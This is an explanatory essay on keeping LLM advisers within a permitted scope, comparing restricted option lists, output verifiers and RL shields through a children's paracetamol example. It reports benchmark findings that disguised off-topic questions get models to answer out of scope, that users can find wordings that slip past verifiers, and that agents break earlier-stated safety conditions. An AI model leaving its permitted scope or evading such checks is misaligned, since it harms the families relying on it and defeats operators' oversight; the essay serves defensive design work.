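# Keeping AI advice within its permitted scope: restricting the options beforehand or checking the output afterwards

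## Advisory systems, permitted scope and the two places to enforce it

An advisory system is software that recommends, explains or warns, and leaves the decision to a person or another system. In medicine, such software is usually called clinical decision support. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the term covers computerised alerts and reminders, clinical guidelines, summaries of patient data and diagnostic support. Many newer advisory systems run on a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on large amounts of text and composes an answer to whatever the user types.

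An LLM will attempt almost any question, but the organisation that deploys it usually wants it to answer only some. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an LLM in a clinical research platform that is meant to answer questions about configuration and documentation, but is asked by a user which treatment to choose. Even a correct answer could breach regulation or professional norms. Engineers can enforce the limit before the model reasons, by fixing the permitted answers it chooses from, or afterwards, by letting it answer freely and checking the result before the user sees it.

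### A medicines adviser for parents

Suppose a hospital group offers parents a chat service about childhood illness. For a child under 12, the service may suggest only rest and fluids, a dose of the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol in British sources) according to the child's weight band, a visit to a pharmacist, or emergency care.

The list is short for good reasons. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2021), in *Acetaminophen Dosing Tables for Fever and Pain in Children*, calls wrong doses one of the biggest problems parents have with the drug. *Paracetamol use in infants and young children*, an article in the Pharmaceutical Journal, describes a review of 14 children with acute liver failure after an overdose, 12 of them under five. Caregivers' errors included giving double doses and giving a second product that also contained paracetamol.

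The correct dose, on the other hand, is easy to put in a table. MedlinePlus' *Acetaminophen dosing for children* gives 5 mL of standard syrup (160 mg per 5 mL) for a child of 24 to 35 pounds and 7.5 mL for 36 to 47 pounds, rising to 20 mL at 96 pounds or more. The table comes with conditions: at most four doses in 24 hours, no second medicine containing acetaminophen, and a call to a health care provider before any dose for a child under two.

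Much of what falls outside the list is ordinary medical advice. In *Medicines for babies and children*, the NHS tells parents that they can give ibuprofen to children who are at least three months old and weigh more than 5 kg, unless they have chickenpox or dehydration. A family doctor might well recommend it, but the hospital group's adviser is not permitted to, because the group limited the adviser to one painkiller and one table.

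### Who sets the scope, and how it becomes a list

The permitted scope S(x) is the set of outputs that the adviser may deliver in reply to a request x. Several bodies can help set it, starting with the regulator. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains which decision-support functions fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, and adds that the agency's existing policies still cover functions that are devices, including those for patients or caregivers. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) dates the current revision to January 6, 2026 and reports that many of the older policies are unchanged.

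A regulator can also set the options. In *Paracetamol*, a notice about products entering the market by the end of 2011, the British authorities replaced the old children's dosing with narrower age bands, each with a single dose. Hospitals dose by body weight, but according to the notice, this is not always practical for parents at home.

An employer may narrow the scope further within the limits of the law, as the hospital group did with ibuprofen. A clinical board of paediatricians and pharmacists then writes the conditions that determine when the dose is removed from the list and which symptoms leave emergency care as the only option. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that the risk criteria behind a safety specification should ideally come from collective deliberation, and it keeps the specification separate from the AI system that has to satisfy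 it.

The governance layer, which is separate from the reasoning model, applies these decisions to a particular request. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) describes governance in this working sense as what determines who may decide what, and when a case must go to someone else. In the medicines adviser, the layer first turns the parent's message into a short record of age, weight, doses in the past 24 hours, other medicines and warning signs. It then applies the board's rules to the record to produce S(x).

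*ActGov* (2026) proposes the same division of labour for LLM agents, which carry out tasks through software tools. An LLM sorts the situation into predefined values, and executable rules that administrators have already reviewed make the decision. *Mozi* (2026), a design for drug-discovery agents, uses similar notation to state the aim that an agent should select only from 𝒜<sub>valid</sub>, the valid subset of all actions 𝒜.

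Errors can enter when someone supplies the facts and when a written policy is translated into rules that a computer can run. For example, a parent may type "40", meaning kilograms, when the record uses pounds. On translation, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which LLMs preserved the meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases when translating plain language into a formal planning language. That is a strong reason for people to check the rules line by line. Even after this check, the rules may be bad. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) points out that a system can pass every action through its governance boundary and still enforce a bad policy. If the board types 75 mL instead of 7.5 mL, the adviser can recommend an overdose while staying within its permitted scope.

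### Safety dominance

An advisory system has safety dominance if everything it delivers lies in the permitted scope, whatever the reasoning model produces. More exactly: for every request x and every behaviour of the model, the delivered output is in S(x). With m for the model's behaviour and D(x, m) for what reaches the user, the condition reads

∀x ∀m: D(x, m) ∈ S(x).

The second "every" makes this demanding because it covers a model that misreads the question, a model that a user has talked into misbehaving, and a model that emits random text. Training can make bad behaviour rare, but rare behaviours are covered too, so the property has to come from the parts of the system around the model.

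"Safety dominance" is not a standard phrase, but it is related to three other terms: admissibility, shielding and runtime assurance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) applies admissibility to policies that keep to safe actions. *MetaAct* (2026) lists shielding beside action masking as a way to control an agent's options. In runtime assurance, a monitor hands control to a trusted backup.

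*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a closely related formal design. An LLM proposes an action from a finite vocabulary, a checker that contains no LLM allows or denies it, and a third component carries out allowed actions. If the checker works correctly and no action can bypass it, no sequence of LLM outputs can cause a denied action to be carried out. The paper calls this an authorization guarantee and explicitly says it is not a guarantee about the LLM's behaviour.

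An adviser can have safety dominance without being useful. One that answers every question with "ask a pharmacist" has safety dominance as long as that referral is always in S(x), but few parents would keep using it. Deterministic control can also make answers worse. In tests of *Policy-as-Skill* (2026), a design for LLM decision support, a rule-based controller improved some narrow decisions about when to escalate a case, but applying it to everything could lower accuracy on risk classification and policy questions.

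### One request through both designs

A father writes that his five-year-old son, who weighs 40 pounds, has had four doses of acetaminophen since yesterday evening and is still hot. He asks whether the boy can have ibuprofen between doses.

The governance layer records the boy's age and weight, that he has had four doses in 24 hours, and that he has no warning signs. At 40 pounds the table would give 7.5 mL, but he has reached the four-dose limit, so another dose is no longer an option. S(x) now contains three options: rest and fluids, advice from a pharmacist, and emergency care.

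Under a prior restriction, the governance layer computes S(x) first, and the model can choose only from it. The model reads the father's message along with the three options and returns the number of one of them. If it picks the referral to a pharmacist, the system sends the wording that the board approved for that option. The model can't select ibuprofen, whatever its reasoning, because ibuprofen has no number. If the model returns something that matches no option, the system sends the fallback, which is the output reserved for cases where nothing else is permitted or a check fails. Here the fallback is also the referral to a pharmacist.

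The model can still choose badly within its permitted scope. For example, it might pick rest and fluids for a child who needs an ambulance. The board addresses this by shrinking the list, so that S(x) holds only emergency care once the record contains a warning sign. The fallback must then change too, because a referral to a pharmacist would be outside S(x).

With an output check, the model answers freely, and a separate component, the verifier, decides whether to send the answer. The model might draft a paragraph telling the father to keep the boy drinking, hold off on acetaminophen, and give ibuprofen in the meantime. The verifier picks out the recommendations and compares each with S(x). Ibuprofen is not in S(x), so the verifier blocks the draft and the father gets the fallback, which is the same referral as before.

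The designs differ more when the draft is acceptable. If the model had recommended only fluids and a pharmacist, the father would have received an answer written for him, perhaps with an explanation of the four-dose limit. A numbered list of approved sentences cannot provide that. But the verifier has to interpret free text. If the draft suggested "the other fever syrup in your cupboard", a verifier that searches for drug names would let it through, and safety dominance would fail on that request. An output check satisfies safety dominance only if the verifier never passes an answer outside S(x).

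### A scope written only in the prompt

A simpler arrangement is to copy the board's rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an LLM receives before the user's message, and deliver whatever the model writes. Some versions are more elaborate. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a small program fetches the applicable rules from a governance server before each call to the model and adds them to the prompt. This keeps the rules current and specific to the situation, but whether an answer obeys them still depends on the model.

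In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well models follow such instructions. They built 21 assistants whose prompts listed a role, allowed and forbidden behaviour, and a fallback reply. They asked the assistants off-topic questions, first plainly and then disguised as on-topic ones. Llama-3.3 (70B) refused about 70% of the plain questions and 4% of the disguised ones. GPT-5's refusal rate fell from 98% to 63%, while Claude Opus 4.1 stayed at about 95% and Gemini 2.5 Pro above 99%. The best of these models come close to what the hospital group would want, but Lei and colleagues also found another disguise that got flagship models to answer an out-of-scope coding question.

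More recent figures are higher on average. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on requests that conflict with the system prompt. On average, the models followed the prompt in 97.1% of cases where it confined them to a permitted topic, and in 93.8% of cases across all limits on topic and stance. On a shared set of direct requests to break various kinds of rule, average compliance with the prompt rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override it.

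Models comply less often on longer and harder tasks. In the many-turn conversations of *ComplexIF* (2026), models met 90.6% of requirements in the category that includes staying within scope. *ScopeBench* (2026) put agents under pressure to reach a goal and found that eight models stayed within the stated limits in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. Those agents were taking actions rather than giving advice, so this range should not be applied to a chat service for parents.

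The benchmark figures also don't measure how often an ordinary parent would get an out-of-scope answer, since the researchers wrote many of the requests to provoke one. This hardly matters for safety dominance, because the definition allows no failures and a compliance rate of 97.1% leaves about three in a hundred. Even a perfect score would not establish safety dominance, because a test samples only some of the model's behaviour and the definition covers all of it.

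*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, therefore recommends that checks and constraints be "mechanically enforced" rather than left to the model to obey. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) shows one way to do this. The rules sit outside the text that the model reads, so persuading the model does not change them. A deterministic program applies the rules, and an error in that program blocks the action by default.

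### When the scope is defined and when it is enforced

A prior restriction and an output check differ in when the system enforces the scope, not in when the scope is defined. In the example, both designs use the same S(x), and the board wrote its rules long before the father's message. The prompt-only arrangement defines the scope just as early.

| Arrangement | When the scope is available | What enforces it | Reply to the father |
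|---|---|---|---|
| Prior restriction | Before the model reasons | The closed list of options | Pharmacist, the model's choice from the list |
| Output check | Before the verifier's decision | The verifier, before delivery | Pharmacist, as the fallback after a blocked draft |
| Prompt only | Before the model reasons | Nothing outside the model | Whatever the model writes, possibly ibuprofen |

Dantas and colleagues make a similar distinction for agents, treating specification, verification and enforcement as separate problems. They sort methods by whether verification happens before, during or after execution. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) defines the intended effect first, then uses a verifier to admit or refuse the agent's proposed action before it takes effect.

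For an adviser, it matters whether a check happens before or after the advice is delivered. An output check is "post-hoc" because it follows the model's reasoning, but it still happens before the father reads the answer. If the hospital group instead had a pharmacist review each day's conversations the next morning, she could find the ibuprofen answer and help the board improve its rules, but the boy might already have had the dose.

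## What each design guarantees, and on what assumptions

Both designs can guarantee safety dominance, and each proof is short. Let f(x) be the fallback for request x, and suppose the clinical board has chosen it so that f(x) is always in S(x).

Under a prior restriction, the model returns some text m, and the system looks for an option in S(x) numbered m. If it finds one, it delivers that option. Otherwise it delivers f(x), which is in S(x) by assumption. The delivered option is therefore always in S(x), however the model behaves, because the argument requires no assumption about m.

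Under an output check, the model drafts an answer y, and the verifier V either passes or blocks it. The verifier is sound if

V(x, y) = pass ⇒ y ∈ S(x).

When V passes y, the parent receives y, which is in S(x) because V is sound. When V blocks y, the parent receives f(x). Either way, the delivered output is in S(x).

Soundness is also necessary, because the definition covers even a model that drafts the one wrong answer V would pass.

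Neither design is safer in principle, and each can work like the other. Looking up a number on a list is a very simple output check, and a verifier that passes only word-for-word copies of the board's approved sentences allows exactly the same sentences as the list.

### Where the designs differ in practice

The software has to settle a much harder question in an output check than under a prior restriction. With a prior restriction, a program can decide with certainty whether "2" is the number of one of three options, while an output check has to decide whether a paragraph recommends ibuprofen, which depends on what the words mean. A prior restriction also means the board has already read every sentence, but it works only for answers that somebody can write in advance. An output check can handle an answer that nobody anticipated.

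An unsound verifier is also less reliable when users try to get past it. Its measured false-pass rate is an average over the drafts in a test, but a user who finds one wording that gets past the verifier can keep using it, and for that user the rate is close to 100%. With a closed list, no wording can produce advice that isn't on the list.

The authorization theorem in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* is the output-check proof applied to an agent's actions. Its verifier is a deterministic function σ that takes an action, its parameters and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny". The verifier is sound by definition, because the policy is whatever σ allows. The hospital group's limit, by contrast, is on what a paragraph tells a parent to do, which a verifier has to infer from the wording.

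The paper also notes that the model may still suggest unsafe actions in text. An agent's operator can accept this because a suggestion alone changes nothing, but text is what an adviser delivers. The theorem covers advice only if sending it is one of the controlled actions and σ can examine the content. "Send option 2" qualifies because σ can check the number. If the action were "send this paragraph", σ could control whether the message is sent, but not what it recommends.

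A second theorem in the same paper is relevant to LLM verifiers. If a learned filter reads trusted instructions and untrusted text in one stream, some text has a nonzero probability of making it mistake untrusted text for trusted instructions. The paper only sketches the proof, and the theorem concerns planted instructions, not medical scope. But an LLM verifier reads drafts that a user may have influenced, so nobody should assume it is sound.

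### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose that 5% of the model's drafts are out of scope and that the verifier passes 2% of those (false passes). Of a million drafts, 50,000 are out of scope, and 1,000 of those reach a parent. If the verifier also blocks 3% of acceptable drafts (false blocks), it stops 28,500 of the other 950,000. Adding the 49,000 out-of-scope drafts it catches gives 77,500 fallbacks.

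The hospital group might prefer to let the model try again. Suppose each new draft is independent of the last. The verifier passes 92.25% of drafts, and 0.1% of all drafts are bad but pass. With unlimited retries, every parent eventually gets a draft that passed, so the share of bad answers is 0.1/92.25, or about 1,084 per million.

| After a block | Bad answers per million requests | Fallbacks per million requests |
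|---|---|---|
| Fallback at once | 1,000 | 77,500 |
| One retry, then fallback | about 1,078 | about 6,000 |
| Unlimited retries | about 1,084 | 0 |

The favourable result for retries depends heavily on the assumption that each new draft is independent of the last. Suppose all the out-of-scope drafts come from 5% of requests, such as questions about ibuprofen, and the model goes wrong on these every time. Each retry then produces another bad draft that the verifier might miss. If its misses are independent, three attempts per request let through about 2,940 bad answers per million requests, and unlimited retries let through all 50,000. The hospital group should therefore cap the number of retries and check whether blocks cluster on certain kinds of request.

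### When two components share a wrong fact

A perfect verifier would not help if S(x) were computed from wrong information. Suppose the governance layer misreads the child's age in 0.1% of requests and every such error yields bad advice. For example, a mother writes that her daughter is 11 months old, and the layer records 11 years. The layer then fails to apply the rule about calling a health care provider before giving any dose to a child under two, so a dose stays on the list. Out of a million requests, 1,000 end in bad advice. Safety dominance still holds in all 1,000 cases, because each answer is in the S(x) that the layer computed.

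A second check helps if it doesn't take the age from the governance layer's record. If it uses the date of birth in the hospital's records and wrongly passes 2% of bad answers, only 20 of the 1,000 get through. If it reads "11 years" from the governance layer's record, it compares the dose with the same wrong list and may pass all 1,000. A misread age affects both designs, since both rely on S(x). A hospital group whose verifier misses some bad answers, and whose system also misreads the age, could replace the verifier with a perfect one and still deliver about a thousand bad answers per million.

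Components can also share a fault even if they don't share a record. In a position paper on LLM agents, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that a single fault can make several layers fail together if they all rely on the same LLM. Using a different LLM for each layer helps only partly, because leading models share much of their training data and all the layers read the same plan. One remedy they propose is to base the last layer on a model of the physical system that shares no parameters with the LLM. The nearest equivalent for the medicines adviser is a date of birth taken directly from a database, without an LLM interpreting it.

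### The assumptions behind the proofs

The proofs do not establish whether S(x) is right. It can be wrong because the facts or the rules are wrong, or because the board did not foresee a situation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* recommends starting with conservative rules and widening them as testers find gaps. For S(x) to contain only safe advice, every option on it must be acceptable for every child who could have produced that record. Rest and fluids suit most feverish children but not one with meningitis whose parent failed to mention a rash, and the two children may have identical records.

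S(x) must also never be empty, or the system has nothing it may deliver. It can become empty when different people write rules that each remove options. One rule might remove everything except emergency care when a warning sign is present, while another removes emergency care when the parent says that a doctor has just seen the child. Sending no answer does not solve the problem, because that may be the worst response for a child with a warning sign. The record is short enough to test every case. With 12 ages, nine weight bands, five dose counts and two yes-or-no questions, plus an "unknown" value for each of these five fields, there are 7,020 possible records. A program can compute S(x) for each one and confirm that it contains the fallback.

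Everything the parent sees has to pass through the layer, including suggested follow-up questions, error messages and notifications. Many chat services show words as the model writes them, and if this one did, the father could read about ibuprofen before the verifier had finished. *Look Before You Leap*, the study of checks on agents' actions before they take effect, assumes that nothing bypasses its verifier and that nobody is trying to trick it, but a public chat service has to plan for people who will try to trick the verifier.

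Letting the model explain its choice in its own words can undo a prior restriction. For example, the model might pick the referral to a pharmacist from the closed list, then add a sentence that isn't on the list, such as "Many parents alternate with ibuprofen in the meantime." To prevent this, the board can supply approved explanations, or the system can put the added text through an output check, which again requires a sound verifier.

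The last assumption is that permitted answers do not add up to a forbidden one. If the layer handled each message separately, the adviser could recommend one dose of acetaminophen five times in a day, breaking the four-dose limit even though each answer was in scope. S(x) must therefore depend on the adviser's earlier answers as well as the latest message. Shields, which come from reinforcement learning, deal with safety over several steps more generally.

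### Whether one layer can know enough

Bensalem and colleagues divide an agent's safety into three parts and argue that no single layer can have all the information needed to check all three. Before observing anything, a system can check whether a plan fits the user's intent and the rules. It needs sensor data to check whether it is certified to operate in the current conditions, and it has to be moving to check whether its movements stay safe. In their example, a robot in a care home receives a legitimate instruction to visit three rooms, finds that one is closed for a clinical procedure, and later has to stop for a resident who steps into the corridor.

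The proof uses pairs of cases that a layer cannot tell apart. For example, two runs can have the same plan, with the room open in one and closed in the other. A layer that receives only the plan must return the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one of them. Similar reasoning separates the second stage from the third. The paper concludes that an adequate design must either have at least three separately certified stages or reproduce them inside one component.

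The case for three layers depends on this proof. Bensalem and colleagues also cite benchmarks on which agents perform badly, but they say these results are consistent with the argument rather than proof of it. The figures in their numerical example are illustrative.

The medicines adviser tests the argument because one layer, the governance layer, seems to handle both the rules and the facts. It waits for the child's record and then applies the rules to it. Bensalem and colleagues reject this order for robots because a robot might begin an unauthorised plan before the combined check is complete, and physical actions are hard to undo. An adviser cannot affect the child until it delivers something, so a single check just before delivery loses nothing. Bensalem and colleagues could reply that such a layer contains two stages, but their claim would then be about the order of the checks, and one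 component could carry out both.

The argument is stronger when facts arrive late. Suppose two fathers send identical messages reporting three doses, but in one family the grandmother has given a fourth without telling anyone. The records match but the correct lists differ, so no check that reads only the record can get both right. More layers reading the same record would not help. The adviser needs new information, which it could get by asking who else has looked after the child. Three layers are therefore unnecessary in this test, but timing still matters because a check can certify only what depends on facts available when it runs. To test this on working agents, an experiment could give a one-layer system and a staged system the same facts, then delay some of them. If the argument is right, the one-layer system should do worse than the staged system only when facts arrive late.

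### Advising the model instead of restricting it

In some systems, a separate component judges each request, but the model can ignore the judgement. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with a hard gate. In both, a guard model labels the user's request harmful or harmless. The hard gate answers every request labelled harmful with a fixed refusal. The advisory version puts the label and a short explanation in front of the request and lets the main model answer.

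Let R(x) be the expected risk of the answer on a scale from 0 to 1, where any answer that complies with the policy has risk 0. Let β(e) be an upper limit on the chance that the model gives a non-compliant answer after receiving the warning e. Then

R<sub>advised</sub>(x) ≤ R<sub>gate</sub>(x) + β(e) · Pr(harmful label | x).

The two systems behave the same way on requests labelled harmless. On all other requests, the gate refuses, which carries no risk, while the advised model's risk is at most β(e). If the system forces the model to produce the refusal, β(e) is zero and the two systems are equally safe.

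Huang and colleagues call a version of this result "safety dominance under contract", but it is much weaker than a guarantee that every output lies in S(x). It compares the average risk with that of a hard gate, which can also fail. Their guard model, GuardAdvisor, gave a correct label and a consistent explanation for 86.0% of harmful requests. Any harmful request that GuardAdvisor labels harmless goes through both systems without a warning, so such requests don't affect the comparison.

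Testing cannot show that β(e) is zero. If a test of 10,000 warnings finds no non-compliant answers, the paper's formula puts β(e) below about 1.4% at 95% confidence. A standard bound for tests with no failures is tighter, at about 0.03%. Both figures assume that future requests resemble those in the test.

The paper also suggests that forcing one key word of the refusal is enough and that the model can write freely afterwards. This seems too optimistic, because the proof relies on a fixed template for the remaining words. Without one, an answer that opens with "Please ask a pharmacist" can continue with "but ibuprofen is fine until then".

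### Constraints stated earlier in the conversation

Whether a model follows a rule can depend on how recently the rule appeared in the conversation. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 103 scenarios. In each one, a user gives an agent a task with a safety condition, such as deleting a data file but backing it up first. After an unrelated, harmless conversation of about 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the user asks the agent to resume the task. The user repeats the condition in one version but not in the other, where it still applies and the agent still has access to it in the earlier messages.

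A run counts as a Safe Completion if the agent finishes the task and neither its actions nor the final state breaks the condition. If the agent finishes but either one breaks the condition, the run is an Unsafe Completion. A GHOST event, short for "governance hazard from overlooked safety constraints across turns", is a matched pair of runs in which the agent completes the task safely when the condition is repeated and unsafely when it isn't. Pairing the runs excludes failures by agents that can't do the task safely even with the condition repeated. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had an Unsafe Completion rate of 25.0% without the repeated condition, but a GHOST rate of only 8.5%.

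GPT-5.5's rate of Unsafe Completions was 1.0% when the user repeated the condition and 12.4% when the user did not. Its GHOST rate was 11.5% (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%). The four other models that the researchers accessed through an online service had GHOST rates between 6.8% and 9.1%, and the small Qwen3.5-4B had a rate of 27.8%. In short conversations, however, GPT-5.5 had 1.0% Unsafe Completions whether or not the user repeated the condition, so it evidently understood that the condition still applied when it was not repeated.

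These agents were using tools, and the conditions came from users, so the rates do not carry over directly to an advisory system. They still add to the earlier evidence on scopes stated only in the prompt, because these failures occurred in ordinary conversation, whereas many of the requests in the earlier benchmarks were attempts to provoke a failure. A parent could easily create the same situation by mentioning at the start that a doctor has ruled out acetaminophen, then asking about a fever 60 messages later.

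Shen and colleagues also compared several remedies on Qwen3.5-4B, using the long conversations in which the user did not repeat the condition.

| Method | What it adds | Safe Completions | Unsafe Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| Prompt reminder | A reminder in the prompt | 50.5% | 28.0% |
| TrustAgent | The condition that applies | 54.2% | 5.2% |
| DVR | The condition that applies and an exact verifier | 75.1% | 0.4% |
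| STAR-Guard | Conditions that it extracts itself and a rule-based audit | 81.2% | 1.9% |

DVR comes closest to an output check with a sound verifier, because it has the benchmark's own test of whether the agent broke the condition. With that test, Unsafe Completions fell from 31.1% to 0.4%. Safe Completions rose, so the gain did not come from refusing to act. TrustAgent also had the right condition, but not the exact test, and 5.2% of its runs were still unsafe. DVR still falls short of safety dominance because of the remaining 0.4%. To achieve it, the system would have to withhold anything that still fails the test.

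STAR-Guard, the researchers' own method, works without the benchmark's answers. An LLM stores each condition as a rule when the user states it. When a task resumes, an LLM selects the rules that apply and restates them to the agent, and a deterministic program then allows, repairs or blocks each action. GPT-5.5 had no Unsafe Completions in 515 runs with STAR-Guard. However, the formal guarantee holds only if the LLM steps extract, select and translate the rules correctly. The medicines adviser has the same weakness. S(x) will reflect the doctor's instruction however long the conversation becomes, but only if the layer detects and records that instruction.

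Even a low failure rate matters over many requests. Shen and colleagues prove that if the chance of a violation is at least ε on each occasion, given no violation so far, then the chance of at least one in n occasions is at least

1 − (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

At the 0.1% rate from the verifier example, there is a 63% chance of at least one bad answer in 1,000, and an endless series is certain to contain one. This certainty holds only if the risk per answer doesn't shrink too fast. If the risk started at one half and halved with each answer, the system would have about a 29% chance of never failing. We have no reason to expect an ordinary chat service to improve that quickly. A sound verifier reduces the risk to zero for every violation it covers.

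### The cost in usefulness

An adviser that always refuses is safe but useless, and other designs can have the same problem. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious enough layer in their architecture could block everything, and that their framework does not include a theory of the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

An adviser restricted beforehand to a list of options cannot give useful advice that the list omits. The father cannot learn about ibuprofen from it, and a mother who asks how to store the syrup is referred to a pharmacist. Error rates do not include these losses, because the answers are correct by the standard of S(x). To find them, the hospital group would have to compare the adviser's answers with what a family doctor would have said.

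A major drawback of an output check is that it blocks some good answers, and a stricter verifier tends to block more of them. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the guard model Llama Guard 3 correctly identified 96.1% of harmful requests but only 57.1% of harmless ones, while Granite Guardian identified 89.1% of harmful requests and 92.1% of harmless ones. If the same rates held for drafts, and 5% of drafts were out of scope, Llama Guard 3 would let through about 2,000 bad answers per million drafts and block about 408,000 good ones. Granite Guardian would let through about 5,500 and block about 75,000. Training can move a single model along the same trade-off. GuardAdvisor correctly identified 97.8% of harmful requests and 69.0% of harmless ones after its first stage of training, and 86.0% and 95.1% after the last.

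Some checks cause no false blocks, but they may catch fewer errors. The verifier in *Look Before You Leap* caught 95.8% of invalid computer commands and blocked 10.0% of valid ones. Two of its checks, on a command's syntax and on whether the program exists, never blocked a valid command, but they caught only half of the errors. All the false blocks came from a third check, which compares a command's options with the program's help text and is only as complete as that text. Allowing one ambiguous kind of option reduced false blocks to 7.0% without missing more errors, though the test set contained no errors of that kind. *Look Before You Leap* also proposes blocking commands that fail either of the first two checks and only warning about those that fail the third. That may suit a programmer who can judge the warning, but under safety dominance a warning counts as a pass.

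*Trustworthy Agentic AI* proposes a target of less than 5% false blocks on representative tasks. The 3% in the example would meet it, but the hospital group would still need to check which answers the verifier blocks. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an emergency that the governance layer fails to recognise, but the model recognises it and drafts advice to call an ambulance. With 3% false blocks, 30 families per million requests would get the referral to a pharmacist instead. Safety dominance would still hold, because both answers are in S(x). The board can prevent these false blocks by writing one fixed emergency message, keeping it in S(x) for every request, and having the system deliver it without a check whenever the model selects it.

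## Shields in reinforcement learning: removing options or correcting choices

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward or a penalty. Over many attempts, it learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible.

Learning by trial and error is a problem when some errors are unacceptable, and even a trained policy may still make them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed adding a shield, a separate component that keeps the agent from taking unsafe actions during training and afterwards. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to pick from at each step, which restricts its options beforehand. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces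 the choice if it is unsafe, like an output check with a fallback. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, 2024) calls the two forms pre-shielding and post-shielding. Both come from the same specification and almost the same calculation, so they allow an unusually clean comparison between restricting options and correcting choices.

### From a safety rule to a shield

Building a shield requires a safety specification and an abstract model of the environment. The specification is a formula for what must be true at every step, such as that a tank never overflows. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them, in which breaking the specification leads to an error state.

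The abstract model, or abstraction, describes what the environment can do in response to each action. It can be very coarse and can leave out how likely each outcome is, but it must include everything the real environment might do.

The next step combines the automaton and the abstraction into a two-player safety game. In each round, the environment chooses what the agent observes, and the system chooses an action. The system loses if play ever reaches an error state. Because the environment is treated as an opponent, the system has to cope with the worst sequence of events the abstraction allows.

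The winning region W is the set of game states from which the system can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. To find W, a program starts with all the safe states and removes any state in which the environment could leave the system without an action that stays in the set. Removing a state can make other states fail the same test, so the program repeats this step until it finds no more states to remove.

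Let g be the current game state, l the latest observation and δ(g, l, a) the state that follows action a. The preemptive shield gives the agent the list

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

The post-posed shield lets action a through if δ(g, l, a) is in W, and otherwise substitutes a fixed action a′ for which δ(g, l, a′) is in W. The list of allowed actions is S(x) in this setting, and both shields use the same W to decide which actions belong on it.

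### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres enter per second. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent's job is to save energy, but it isn't told how energy use depends on the water level. The shield only has to stop the tank from overflowing or running dry and enforce the three-second rule.

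Suppose the valve is closed and the level is 98 litres. Opening the valve adds at most 2 litres in the next second, which can fill the tank but not overflow it, so a check of the next step alone would allow this action. But the valve then has to stay open for two more seconds, and the level could reach 104 litres. Once the tank is full, the system has no safe action left, because keeping the valve open may cause an overflow and closing it breaks the three-second rule.

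Working backwards from a full tank gives the real limit.

| Seconds the valve must still stay open | Highest level in the winning region |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 litres |
| 1 | 98 litres |
| 2 | 96 litres |

Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds and can add up to 2 litres in each, so opening it is safe only at 94 litres or below. The paper's limit is 93 because it requires the level to stay below 100 and counts in whole litres. A closed valve must also stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres may drain, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

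The full game is small, with 602 states. The automaton for the specification has six states and the abstraction has 100 levels, which makes 600 combinations. The other two states represent failure and behaviour outside the abstraction. The system can win from most of the 602 states.

A post-posed shield must look as far ahead as a preemptive one, so it needs the same 94-litre limit. If it checked only the next second, it would allow the valve to open at 98 litres and then have no safe action to substitute a second later. Three seconds of look-ahead are enough here because the system can close the valve after that.

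### What the proofs cover

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and interfere as little as possible. The shields are correct because the system starts in W, and every state in W has at least one action that keeps the system there, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only such actions, so the system never breaks the specification. The way W is built also guarantees that the list of safe actions is never empty, which the hospital group had to establish separately by testing every possible record.

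Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, the action would risk breaking the specification whatever the agent did next.

Both results depend on the abstraction. If the real inflow never exceeded 1.2 litres per second, three seconds would add at most 3.6 litres, and opening the valve at 96 would be safe. A shield based on an inflow of 2 litres per second would still block it. This counts as minimal interference because the abstraction contains no information that the inflow is lower.

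The opposite mistake is more serious. If a pressure surge pushed in 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 94 could bring the level to 103. The correctness proof does not rule this out, because it guarantees safety only until the environment does something the abstraction excludes.

The shield's behaviour after the environment departs from the abstraction is a weak point. The game treats any such departure as a win for the system, since the system only has to play well in environments that fit the model. After that, no action can lose the game, so a shield built exactly this way would permit every action from then on. An engineer would probably want the shield to switch to a fallback when it receives an observation that should be impossible.

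A preemptive shield also requires an agent that can choose from a changing list of actions, while a post-posed shield works with an agent that has finished training and needs no information about the shield.

During training, however, the trainer must decide how to reward the agent when a post-posed shield replaces its choice. The trainer can penalise the unsafe choice or give it the same reward as the action that replaced it. The shared reward gives the agent no reason to stop making unsafe choices, while a penalty discourages them but does not guarantee that they disappear. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield after training in both cases.

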